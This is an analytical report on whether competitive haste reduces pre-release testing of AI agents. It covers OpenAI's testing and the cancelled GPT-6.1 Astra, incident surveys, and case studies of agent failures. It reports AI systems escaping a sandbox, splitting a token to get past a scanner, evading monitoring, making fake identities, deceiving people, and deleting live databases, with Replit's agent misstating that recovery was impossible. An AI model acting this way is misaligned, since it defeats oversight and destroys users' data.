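Anderson's comparison of cash-machine fraud gives a real example of liability making companies more careful. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and the banks became careless. American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security, because they spent the money more effectively. The countries differed in other ways too, but the case shows that a company can improve security without spending more once it has to bear the losses.

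Reputation can also discourage a vendor from shipping too early if buyers hear about failures and can tell who caused them. But a retailer whose agent deletes records may keep quiet, and if it does speak up, the vendor can blame the permissions the retailer chose. Buyers' demand for reliability also does little to discourage early release when they can't compare failure rates, because every vendor will promise reliability. The incentive to hurry is therefore probably strongest when harms are rare or delayed, such as those caused by hostile messages that manipulate the agent.

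### Evidence from protein structures

In structural biology, competition seems to lower the quality of research even though outsiders can measure that quality. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein tested this in *Race to the Bottom* (2025) using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. Each entry has standard quality measures, such as how finely the data resolve the molecule and how well the proposed structure fits the data.

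Hill and Stein modeled a scientist deciding how long to work on a project. More time improves the result but gives a rival longer to publish first. Important projects attract more rivals, so the model predicts that scientists will rush the most important work and do it less well. To test this, Hill and Stein estimated each structure's potential from what scientists could have known beforehand. Structures with higher potential attracted more competition, took less time and were of lower quality.

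Important proteins might be harder to work on, just as differences in difficulty complicate the field data on software defects. Hill and Stein addressed this problem by looking at research groups whose funding and careers depended less on publishing first. Difficulty alone should have made important structures just as poor in those groups' work, but the link between a protein's potential and both the speed and quality of the work was weaker. These groups may have differed from university laboratories in their methods as well as their incentives, but the comparison is better than anything available for software vendors.

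This finding is the best evidence that a race can lower quality even when nobody imposes a deadline, because the scientists chose when to stop. Vendors make the same trade-off between speed and quality when they set a launch date. Buyers of agents have no equivalent of the archive's quality measures, which would tend to make the effect larger for vendors. But a vendor has to support its product after the sale and may have to compensate customers, while a scientist who publishes a slightly imprecise structure usually keeps the credit. Racing probably lowers the quality of agents too, at least in ways buyers cannot see, but the size of the effect cannot be estimated from this study because there is no way to convert lost precision in a protein structure into an agent's error rate.

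### Evidence from drug approvals

Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied how deadlines affect decisions about drug safety. Since 1992, American law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collect fees from drug companies, and in return the agency has committed to deadlines for its reviews. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), they found that approvals bunched in the weeks just before the deadlines.

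They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The odds of a later safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high in the deadline group, and the odds of later needing the most serious type of warning were 4.4 times as high. Both estimates were very uncertain because such events are rare. For withdrawals, the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

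FDA staff challenged the data in a letter to the journal. They argued that the study had put some drugs in the wrong group, and that correcting this left the differences no longer statistically significant. Carpenter and his co-authors reran their analysis on revised data and maintained that drugs approved just before a deadline still had more safety problems. There were so few withdrawals that moving a handful of drugs between groups can change the result considerably, so the figure of 5.5 is unreliable. A later study by Carpenter and other colleagues, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), again linked approvals just before a deadline with more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts.

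Reviewers may also leave the most doubtful drugs until last. Those drugs would have more problems later even if the deadline had no effect on the quality of the review. The 2012 study of the agency's advisory committees suggested that deadlines interfered with discussion late in the process, which supports the idea that haste caused some of the harm. However, nobody assigned drugs to early and late decisions at random.

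The FDA had no product to sell and no competitors, so this evidence is about the effect of a deadline on checking, not the effect of market pressure. The manufacturers had also finished their main trials before the review began. The closest parallel at an agent vendor is the meeting a few days before launch where someone must decide whether a doubtful test result is serious enough to delay the release. A drug reviewer has a full set of trial results to consult, but a vendor that spent its testing time on late features may have to decide with very few results, and can justify shipping by planning to patch problems later.

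## How thoroughly models and agents are tested before release

Testers reportedly had only days to examine a new OpenAI model in 2025, compared with six months for GPT-4. This is the most direct evidence that time pressure has reduced testing at a model developer, but it comes from a single newspaper report. In 2026 OpenAI delayed one release and cancelled another over safety concerns. Agent vendors publish so little about their tests that outsiders cannot tell whether the vendors test less than they used to.

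### What makes testing thorough

Evaluation depth is how much of an agent's likely behaviour testers examine before release. It depends on how much time they have, what range of situations they cover, how independent they are and how closely their tests resemble real use.

Running tests often takes less time than preparing them. If each trial of the refund agent takes two minutes and the vendor runs 20 at once, 3,000 trials take five hours. If one result in ten is doubtful and an employee spends three minutes judging each, that adds 15 hours. Writing 3,000 realistic complaints and fixing the faults they reveal could take weeks.

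Running many trials is little use if they are too alike. Suppose an agent that handles refunds fails on one request in 1,000, and every failure involves a customer who paid partly with a gift card. If those customers make one request in 30, the agent fails on 3% of their requests. A vendor that tests 100 gift-card refunds has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, while a vendor that runs 3,000 trials without a gift card will see none.

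Independent testing helps because the engineers who wrote the agent's instructions tend to test the situations they had in mind while writing. An outside tester will think of other situations and has no launch deadline to meet.

Realistic tests are harder to build for agents than for ordinary software. A vendor's trial shop may have ten tidy orders, while the retailer's records contain duplicate customers and half-cancelled purchases. A language model can also behave differently when there are signs that it is being tested, so an agent might reject a suspicious refund in the trial shop but pay it in the real one.

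Time pressure does not necessarily reduce every aspect of testing equally. A vendor with one day left to test an agent for a retailer can run thousands of ready-made hostile messages against it. This widens the range of tests considerably, but the vendor may still never try the agent on the retailer's own records.

### The report of shorter testing at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time for safety tests. The Decoder's summary of the story, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, says GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers had only days for o3, which OpenAI was about to release. People involved said the tests were less thorough and had too few resources. Another summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), says the newspaper had eight sources. Both summaries linked the change to competition,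 one with American rivals and the other with Chinese companies such as DeepSeek.

The newspaper also reported two complaints. The first was that OpenAI had committed to testing whether someone could adapt a model for misuse, such as developing biological weapons, but had reportedly done so only with older, less capable models. This testing involves training a version of the model on specially chosen data and often needs outside experts. The second was that OpenAI tested checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model still in development. A former technical employee called this bad practice.

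OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no standard required the special training tests, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods.

People close to the work said that competition had left them less time and made their tests worse, which fits the argument about hurry well. But the two periods may not be comparable, because six months was the time for all of GPT-4's testing, whereas "days" was the time some staff and outside groups had. Automation could also let a tester do in one night what used to take a month, so thoroughness probably fell much less than testing time did. The summaries also don't mention any fault in o3 that a longer test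 would have caught. The disputed tests mostly concerned severe misuse, which matters less to a kitchen retailer than whether the model pays the right customer.

Testing an early checkpoint gives testers more time, but the product may change before release. OpenAI arranged for outside testers to assess several of GPT-5's abilities, including deception, cyberattacks and working alone for long periods, and gave them early checkpoints. The refund agent's vendor could similarly give testers the week-six version of its product. They would get three more weeks before a week-nine launch, but their results might not apply to anything the engineers changed after week six.

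No known source gives consistent figures for how long outside testers had with each major model released since then. Such figures could also overstate how much testing was done, because a tester with three weeks of access might spend the first week on technical problems or receive the final version only two days before launch.

### What developers' own rules allow

The largest model developers publish safety frameworks, as laws in some places now require, setting out which dangerous abilities they test for and which safeguards they need before release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk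 of severe harm. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar provision, on the reasoning that Anthropic would add little to a risk that a rival had already created.

These clauses fit the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe, in which a team's safety depends on what its rivals choose. However, the clauses apply to safeguards and do not allow a company to skip tests of a model's abilities. OpenAI must also announce any change, which discourages it from using the clause. The clauses are evidence of what the two companies wanted to be free to do, but not evidence that either did it.

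Testing can also be weak for reasons other than lack of time. Suppose a developer tests a model for misalignment (pursuing aims the developer did not intend), finds no sign of it, and concludes that the risk of catastrophe is low. An outside reviewer might agree that the risk is low, but only because the model cannot yet do much damage, and might doubt that the tests would have detected misalignment.

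Extra weeks of testing would not help much if the available tests cannot detect the problem. A model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe could still make expensive mistakes with refunds.

### Releases and training that OpenAI held back

OpenAI held back work on its models several times in 2026. Only two of these decisions concerned a release to customers. The others concerned training or internal use, though news stories often group them all together.

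OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the clearest examples of what existing tests can miss. It describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. During one internal evaluation, staff told the model to post its results only on Slack, the messaging service the company uses, but the public instructions for the task said to submit them to GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted the results to GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked an access token that the model was trying to use. The model split the token into two disguised parts and reassembled it later, so the complete token never passed through the scanner.

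OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions. When it reran a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. Another month of the old tests might have found nothing, because they were not realistic enough. OpenAI found the problem through limited, monitored use, much as a retailer might in a pilot where an employee confirms every refund.

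The first delayed release was GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release over several weeks to strengthen and test protections, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). It had concluded that Astra, given suitable tools, could find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. Earlier in the summer, OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted a major one on 28 August. Astra came out on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) described it as a step towards agents that do complex professional work on their own, and said it raised questions about how safely anyone could deploy them.

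The second was GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. On 28 September the company said it would not do so because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that in alignment tests the model deceived people more readily than earlier models did and more often overstepped its limits to finish a task. An agent with both faults might refund the wrong customer and then report that all went well.

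Three days earlier, OpenAI had paused the training of its latest models because its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites. The company said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). This separate decision applied to training and did not withdraw any product from customers.

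Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra probably did OpenAI some harm. The announcement came a day before the company's annual developer event, and Jackson noted that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* that people had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help, which is what buyers of agents want. Jackson also considered the suspicion that the cancellation was a publicity stunt. He thought many people in the industry sincerely believed in the dangers, and pointed out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

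So a leading developer will sometimes give up an early launch when a test finds a serious enough problem. This counts against the view that competition always overrides safety concerns. It is weaker evidence about whether competition reduces the amount of testing, because a test can stop a release only if someone runs it. The decisions also came at an unusual time, when agents had attacked outside organisations, lawmakers were pressing companies to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown. An agent vendor under no outside scrutiny has less reason to delay a release.

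OpenAI was also releasing models quickly at the time. It released GPT-6 Sol and Luna less than three weeks after Astra, and GPT-6.1 Astra would have come within two months of the original. Gangwar called this breakneck speed. A company can release models quickly and still hold back a version that fails, but vendors who build on its models have to run another round of tests for each new one.

### What the extra time bought

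OpenAI published unusually detailed test results for Astra, and some apply directly to the refund agent. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) describes tests in realistic browsing and workplace settings and reports that Astra was significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take harmful actions such as making unauthorised transactions or deleting data.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of prompt injection attacks hidden in outside material, such as a customer's complaint, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. At those rates, about two out of 1,000 such attacks would succeed, down from 38. However, OpenAI trained Astra against the same kind of automated attacker that it used in the test, so a person who tries something new may succeed more often.

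In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Another test gave models a tempting way to cheat on extremely hard or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of trials, while OpenAI recorded no such attempts by Astra.

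The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published less reassuring findings 25 days after the release. As Jackson reported, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in the institute's simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

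The two sets of tests covered different situations, so both results can be correct. The model often appeared to recognise that it was in a simulation, which makes the institute's result harder to apply to real use. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's work on this kind of testing, still found the behaviour concerning because the model also attacked targets it had described as real. OpenAI had spent several extra weeks on safeguards, and its own results would not have led a buyer to expect this behaviour. Independent testers using different scenarios can evidently reveal behaviour that giving the developer's own testers more time does not.

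OpenAI has also revised the system card since launch. Six days after publication, it added a fuller warning that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. On 22 September, it corrected some scores on a health benchmark, a standard set of test questions, because it had set up the test incorrectly. The correction is weak evidence of rushed testing, because teams with plenty of time also make such mistakes and a company has to recheck its results to find them.

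Testing can reveal a weakness without preventing a release. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was less reliable for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI judged that this weakness did not outweigh the model's improvements and released it with additional monitoring of its actions. Critics can object to how much risk OpenAI accepted without claiming that it skipped any tests.

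Several academics welcomed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra but doubted that company testing was enough. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford argued that training a model to do better on the test where a fault appeared does not necessarily fix the fault. For example, if the retailer's refund agent fails a gift-card test, the vendor might add gift cards to its instructions but leave it just as likely to fail with store credit. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, pointed out that tests of single agents cannot always predict how a group will behave. If the refund agent exchanges messages with a supplier's agent, the two may never have been tested together by either vendor.

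### What agent vendors publish about their tests

Model developers' tests do not cover other parts of the finished product, such as the vendor's own software or the retailer's payment system. Much less information is available about tests of whole agents than about tests of models. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information, such as guardrails, evaluations and third-party testing, about each of the 30 products in their 2025 index. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries, or 56%. The share was 66% for enterprise agents, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products that can use tools.

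Test results were rarer still. Of the 30 products, 25 had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information about testing by outsiders. Only four had a safety document that covered the agent and not just the underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that train their own models. By comparison, nine products had published results on capability benchmarks.

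Enterprise vendors mostly treated safety as a matter of compliance and data security. HubSpot, for instance, holds several certifications and had a security firm try to break into Breeze, but it published neither the method nor the results. Such a test can show whether an outsider can steal a retailer's records, but it would not normally show how often the agent refunds the wrong order.

These gaps give buyers a reason to ask questions, but they are weak evidence that vendors skipped tests. The researchers used only public information, and marked an entry "none found" when their search turned up nothing and "none" only when they had confirmed there was nothing to find. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 responded with substantive comments. A vendor might have run thousands of trials and kept the results private, perhaps because publishing them would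 help attackers or hurt sales. On these figures alone, the share of products with internal safety tests could be anywhere from 17% (the five with published results) to 100%.

The differences between companies also suggest that haste is not the main explanation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are racing one another as openly as any companies in the industry, yet they publish some of the most extensive safety information. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only product with public information in all eight categories. Size probably matters, because a large company can afford a safety team and attracts more questions from governments and journalists. A small vendor may publish nothing because it lacks staff, even if it is not rushing. The index describes what was public at the end of 2025, and vendors may have published more since.

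### How teams test agents in practice

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Their main results concern the 86 survey responses about agents already in use or in a pilot. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 14 had an agent in full use and six were running pilots.

In a survey by Pan and colleagues, 74% of responses about deployed agents reported human evaluation, in which experts, operators or users check whether the output is correct. Another 'language model' judged the output in 52%, and 42% used fixed rules. Pan and colleagues report that the 74% depend primarily on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, so the figure doesn't show how many relied on it most. Every survey question was optional, and only 31 responses covered this one.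 Even if those 31 were a random sample, the true share using human evaluation could plausibly be anywhere between about 57% and 86%.

The 74% also includes two different kinds of human evaluation. An expert may check a set of trial refunds before launch, or an employee may approve each real refund while the agent is in use. Approving each refund can prevent harm very effectively, but it is not a test before release, and it stops protecting the retailer once someone switches off the approval step.

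Fifteen of the interviewed teams (75%) used no benchmark, which the researchers define as a prepared set of tasks with expected answers. These teams relied on user feedback, on monitoring the agent in use, and on A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different groups of users and compare the results. For the refund agent, an A/B test might give half the customers a version with new instructions. The test is realistic, but customers discover any faults while their own money is at stake.

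The teams gave reasons for the lack of benchmarks that had little to do with release dates:

- In regulated fields there was no public data, so experts had to write and label examples themselves. For two teams this took months.
- One vendor's customers each had their own tools and local ways of speaking, so a benchmark for one would not have suited another.
- Some mistakes appear only much later. A team whose agent handled insurance work learned of errors through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients.

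Programming is easier to test, because running the code shows whether it works. Five teams built their own benchmarks, and four of those teams started from material they already had, such as logs and support requests. A retailer with three years of refund decisions could do the same, though it would first have to remove the decisions its employees got wrong.

Haste may still play a part in this. If a good benchmark takes four months to build, a vendor with nine weeks cannot build one, and its engineers may truthfully say that no benchmark exists. If the schedule had been cut from 14 weeks, restoring the lost five would not help that launch, because 14 weeks is also too short. The vendor would need a much longer schedule, or a benchmark it can reuse for later customers. The teams were also volunteers with working products, and the researchers found many of them through their own professional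 networks, so teams that had rushed and failed were less likely to be included.

### Limiting the agent instead of testing it more

Many teams compensate for limited testing by restricting what the agent can do. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of deployed agents took at most about ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% took fewer than five. Of the 20 interviewed teams, 16 used a structured workflow, in which people set the order of the main tasks in advance. Others gave the agent read-only access to records, or released it to their own employees first, where a mistake would do less damage.

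A limit on steps greatly reduces the number of situations a team has to consider. If the refund agent has four tools, there are 1,024 possible sequences of five tool calls (4 to the power of 5) and more than a million sequences of ten. Most would never occur, but a vendor can examine a fair sample of the five-call sequences and only a very small share of the ten-call ones. A £100 cap on each refund also helps because it limits the cost of any single failure that the tests missed.

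The amount of testing is therefore a poor measure of risk unless one also knows what the agent is allowed to do. An agent that drafts replies for an employee to send may need only 200 trials, while one that pays refunds overnight may need many thousands. The teams mostly said they limited their agents because the work was difficult, the model's plans were unpredictable and each step took time to run. Some vendors may also set a limit because they are short of time. If the refund agent's engineers have time to test only five steps properly before 1 October and restrict the agent to those five, the deadline makes the product less useful without making it less safe.

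This approach protects accuracy better than security. The interviewed teams said they put quality and correctness first, and tended to assume that restrictions such as read-only access would keep their agents secure. Yet 69% of the deployed agents in the survey retrieved confidential data. An agent that can only read records can still reveal a customer's address if a hostile message causes it to include the address in a reply.

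The limits have probably loosened since 2025. Models can now work for hours or days, and in September 2026 OpenAI introduced Dots, a line of always-on agents running on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model suggests that checking each action separately is not enough for such products, because a sequence of actions can look unacceptable even when each one looks acceptable by itself.

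When tasks are long, testing also takes a minimum amount of time that extra computers cannot reduce. If an agent takes three days to complete a task, a full trial takes three days, however many the vendor runs at once. Four rounds of testing take at least 12 days, plus the time for repairs between rounds. A vendor with one week left before launch could complete two rounds at most.

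## Incidents in deployed agents and how many can be traced to haste

Deployed agents have deleted databases, exposed customers' records and run up large bills. Nobody knows what share of these incidents haste caused. Accounts of them often identify a missing safeguard but seldom include whether anyone left it out to save time. Surveys count the companies that have had an incident but don't cover how thoroughly anyone tested the agents.

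### Why the surveys disagree

Most of the surveys come from companies that sell protection for agents. Gravitee (2026), which makes software for managing agents, reported that 88% of firms had experienced or suspected an incident. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit association, found 65% in a survey for Token Security. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports 47% from a similar survey for Zenity. NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026) gives one in five.

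The analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), working for Cequence Security, found that agents had acted outside their intended scope at 65% of companies (Mascellino, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, 2026). *Human by Design* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, cites a study BSI published in October, in which 75% of organisations had had an AI failure within a year.

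| Sponsor | Respondents | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitee | 750 technology executives in the US and UK | Experienced or suspected security or privacy incident with an agent, past year | 88% |
| Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | Agent-related incident, past year | 65% |
| Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals | Security incident involving an agent, past year | 47% |
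| Cequence Security | 202 technology and security leaders | Agent acted outside its intended scope | 65%, of all respondents 29% with measurable impact |
| NeuralTrust | 160 security leaders | At least one agent-related breach | 20% |
| BSI | Businesses | Failure of any AI system, not only an agent, past year | 75% |

Wording accounts for much of the spread. A retailer could truthfully answer yes to Gravitee's question if it suspected its refund agent of making a strange payment, even if it later learned that an employee had made it. nocode.tech's *88% of Companies Have Already Seen AI Agent Security Failures* quotes one report in which a company found during rollout that an agent supposed only to read records was making requests with greater permissions. That is a serious fault, but the quotation doesn't mention any harm.

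In EMA's survey, the incident rate depends heavily on what counts as an incident. About 131 of the 202 respondents (65%) had seen an agent act out of scope. At 72 of these companies (36% of all respondents), someone caught the problem before it did damage. The other 59 (29%) reported measurable impact, which SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* says included data exposure, disruption, financial consequences and damage to reputation. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) treats the 29% as a share of the 65%, which would make it only 19% of all respondents. But the near-misses and the harmful cases add up to 65% only if both are shares of everyone surveyed.

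Token Security's survey is hard to reconcile with EMA's. Every incident Token's respondents reported had a material business impact, while more than half of the companies in EMA's survey that had out-of-scope actions caught them in time. Perhaps Token's respondents didn't count near-misses as incidents.

Survey results also depend on who responds. All respondents to the Economist Enterprise survey had agents running, which helps to explain the 98%. People may also be more willing to answer questions about agent security after something has gone wrong. *The agent security gap*, a survey of 107 mostly mid-sized firms, found that 54% had had an incident or near-miss, and it warns that its respondents selected themselves.

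Surveys about AI in general vary just as widely. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) covers a survey of 3,221 executives at large employers in Europe, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Four in five said an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leaders within a year. Counting only incidents that reach senior leaders should give a lower figure than counting all incidents, yet this one is higher than most of those in the table.

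At the other extreme, *Nur jedes zehnte Unternehmen gegen KI-gestützte Angriffe gerüstet* (2026) ("Only one company in ten is prepared for AI-assisted attacks") reports incidents at one in six German companies. The Munich Eye's *German companies unprepared for AI-based cyber attacks* says the study covered about 500 companies, only half of which used AI. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI (not the British body with the same initials), and the testing association TÜV commissioned the study. It concerns cyberattacks connected with AI, so its low figure measures agent failures no better than the high figures do.

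### From companies to agents and tasks

No survey in the table gives a failure rate per agent or per task. A company that has had an incident answers yes once, whether it has had one or 50, and whether it runs one agent or 200.

A large percentage of companies can report an incident simply because they run many agents. If each agent has a 5% chance of an incident in a year, independently of the others, a company with one agent has a 5% chance of reporting one, while a company with 20 has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20). In EMA's survey, more than 43% of companies ran between six and 20 agents, and nearly 40% ran more. A result of 65% could therefore describe agents that each go 20 years between incidents on average. It could also describe much worse agents, with a few at each affected company causing incidents every week.

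Workload varies even more. If a retailer's refund agent handles 2,000 requests a day and has one incident in a year, its incident rate is one in 730,000. If another retailer's agent handles 100 requests a day and also has one incident in a year, its rate is one in 36,500. Both retailers would give the same answer to a survey, even though the second agent's rate is 20 times as high.

To test the third premise, researchers would need the number of tasks each agent performed, the number and severity of its incidents, and some measure of how thoroughly its vendor had tested it. They would also need to compare agents that do similar work with similar permissions. The surveys give at most a rough idea of how many companies have had some kind of trouble.

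A survey by Kroll, which sells risk advice, links incidents to how well companies protect themselves. It found that 76% of organisations had had a security incident involving AI applications or models in two years. The figure was 89% for organisations with very low cyber maturity and 54% for those with very high maturity. Mature organisations are probably better at noticing incidents, so the real difference could be larger. But they may also have bigger budgets and more cautious staff, which could explain part of the difference. The result fits the idea that controls prevent incidents, but Kroll measured the organisations' security, not their vendors' testing, so it is little help in judging whether five more weeks of testing by a vendor would prevent them.

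### What sponsors gain from high figures

A high incident figure helps the surveys' sponsors sell their products. Gravitee sells software for managing agents, Token Security sells software that controls which systems agents can reach, and Zenity sells software that monitors what agents do. Token Security and Zenity each paid for their own survey and helped write the questions, but the Cloud Security Alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers.

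Sponsors can raise a figure without inventing data by counting suspected incidents, leading with the largest percentage, or leaving a disappointing survey unpublished. Some also overstate a result when they describe it later. Gravitee's 88% included firms that only suspected an incident, but its *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026) describes over 80% of firms in every major industry as reporting breaches and leaks. Zenity's chief executive said that agents routinely exceeded their permissions at nine in ten organisations, but the survey's figure for organisations where this had happened was 53%. He seems to have counted everyone except the 8% who said it never happened.

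Commercial interest alone doesn't make a finding false. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* makes this point about IBM's yearly study of data breaches, whose findings favour security products that IBM sells. Comparisons within one survey, such as between EMA's near-misses and harmful cases, are still useful because the sponsor's influence on the questions affects both.

### Agents without security approval

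Many companies have agents that their security teams did not know about. In the survey for Token Security, 82% had discovered at least one in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. In the survey for Zenity, 54% reported between one and 100 agents that nobody had officially approved.

These agents are evidence that the buyer, not the vendor, skipped checks. They turned up most often in internal automation and scripting, and on language-model platforms where staff can build their own assistants.

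According to SecureWorld, chief information or technology officers approved 54.5% of agent deployments in EMA's survey, while security chiefs had that authority at only 15.8% of organisations. The other organisations may still have reviewed security, because a technology chief can ask the security team for advice before approving a deployment. In the same survey, 67.8% of respondents said a security or governance review had delayed or stopped a deployment.

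Only 32% of EMA's respondents could detect and contain an out-of-scope action automatically within minutes, while about 55% needed hours and manual work. If a vendor misses a defect that makes a refund agent pay every claim twice, at an extra £3,000 an hour, a company that contains the problem in ten minutes loses £500, while one that takes six hours loses £18,000 from the same defect.

### A rule for attributing an incident to haste

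An incident can follow a rushed launch even if haste didn't cause it. Sorting cases by a fixed rule at least avoids treating every missing safeguard as evidence of deadline pressure.

For this purpose, a check is a test, review, approval step or technical limit that was available at the time and would probably have prevented the harm or reduced it. A deadline is documented if a contract, an internal record or a person involved gives a date that the team was working to. Each case then belongs in one of three groups:

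- **Deadline and omitted check:** there is evidence of both.
- **Omitted check only:** someone left out a check, but there is no evidence of a deadline.
- **Neither:** there is no evidence of an omitted check or a deadline.

Suppose the refund agent's vendor postpones its trials with hostile messages from September to November so that it can launch on 1 October. If an attacker then tricks the agent with a hostile message in October, and an internal email records the decision, the case belongs under "deadline and omitted check". If we know only that the vendor never ran those trials, the case belongs under "omitted check only", because the vendor might have been short of time or might never have thought of running them.

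It also matters who left out the check, since a buyer's haste is weak evidence about the vendor's testing.

### Six cases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had instructed it to change nothing without his permission, but nothing enforced that instruction, and the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,000 executives. The agent's messages then stated, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and within days the company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically. Such separation is routine in ordinary software, so Replit had left out a standard safeguard.

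**PocketOS, April 2026.** PocketOS supplies software to car rental businesses. Its coding agent, Cursor running on a Claude Opus model, hit a credential problem while working in a test environment. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) reports that the agent then deleted the company's live database and backups in nine seconds. Customers' reservations disappeared, and rental businesses could not operate normally.

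Railway, the company that hosted the database, had made some of the decisions that contributed to the data loss. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* reports that Railway's programming interface did not require confirmation and that the backups were on the same storage volume as the data. Railway's dashboard for human users already had a 48-hour safeguard that the programming interface lacked. PocketOS had also left a credential with too much power where the agent could access it, and Cursor had let the agent run a destructive command without approval.

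The agent later wrote that it had not checked the documentation before running the command. This text is a plausible description of the mistake, but it is not a reliable record of why the model acted as it did, and it gives no information about the vendor's schedule. Accounts of the damage differ. Halamish and Tokarev write that some recent data was permanently lost, while ITPro reports that Railway recovered the deleted data.

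**Amazon.** AWS, Amazon's cloud business, was both vendor and buyer of the coding agent Kiro. While troubleshooting, Kiro chose to delete and recreate part of a live environment, causing an outage of about 13 hours in a service that customers use to analyse their costs. Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and later required a second engineer to review access to live systems. The missing check was therefore in how Amazon used the agent, though better tests of Kiro might still have shown that it was liable to choose such a drastic repair.

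Sears Home Services' AI customer-service system exposed 3.7 million customer records through a public database or interface. Whoever stored the records for the company was responsible for restricting access to them and did not. Halamish and Tokarev count this as damage by an agent, but an outsider could have read the records without the chatbot taking any action. Testing the chatbot in thousands of conversations would not have revealed the exposure.

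An agent adding information to a company's records got stuck in a loop and made 2.3 million requests to an outside service over a weekend, costing $47,000. A spending limit would have stopped it. The buyer could have set one, but a vendor could also have made a limit the default.

Security researchers found that hostile text in material read by GitHub Copilot, a coding agent, could lead it to run commands on a developer's computer. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, fixed the flaw in August 2025. *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* (Mills, 2026) mentions it among the weaknesses highlighted in IBM's breach study. The flaw is a vendor's defect but not an incident, because only researchers demonstrated it. We can't tell from the flaw which tests Microsoft ran, because thorough testing can also miss faults.

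| Case | Who made the decision that mattered | Omitted check | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Vendor | Separate live and development databases | Omitted check only |
| PocketOS | Host, with the buyer and vendor contributing | Confirmation before deletion, separate backups | Omitted check only |
| Amazon | Amazon, as user of its own agent | Review of access to live systems | Omitted check only |
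| Sears Home Services | Buyer or its supplier | Restricted access to records | Omitted check only |
| Weekend of requests | Buyer | Spending limit | Omitted check only |
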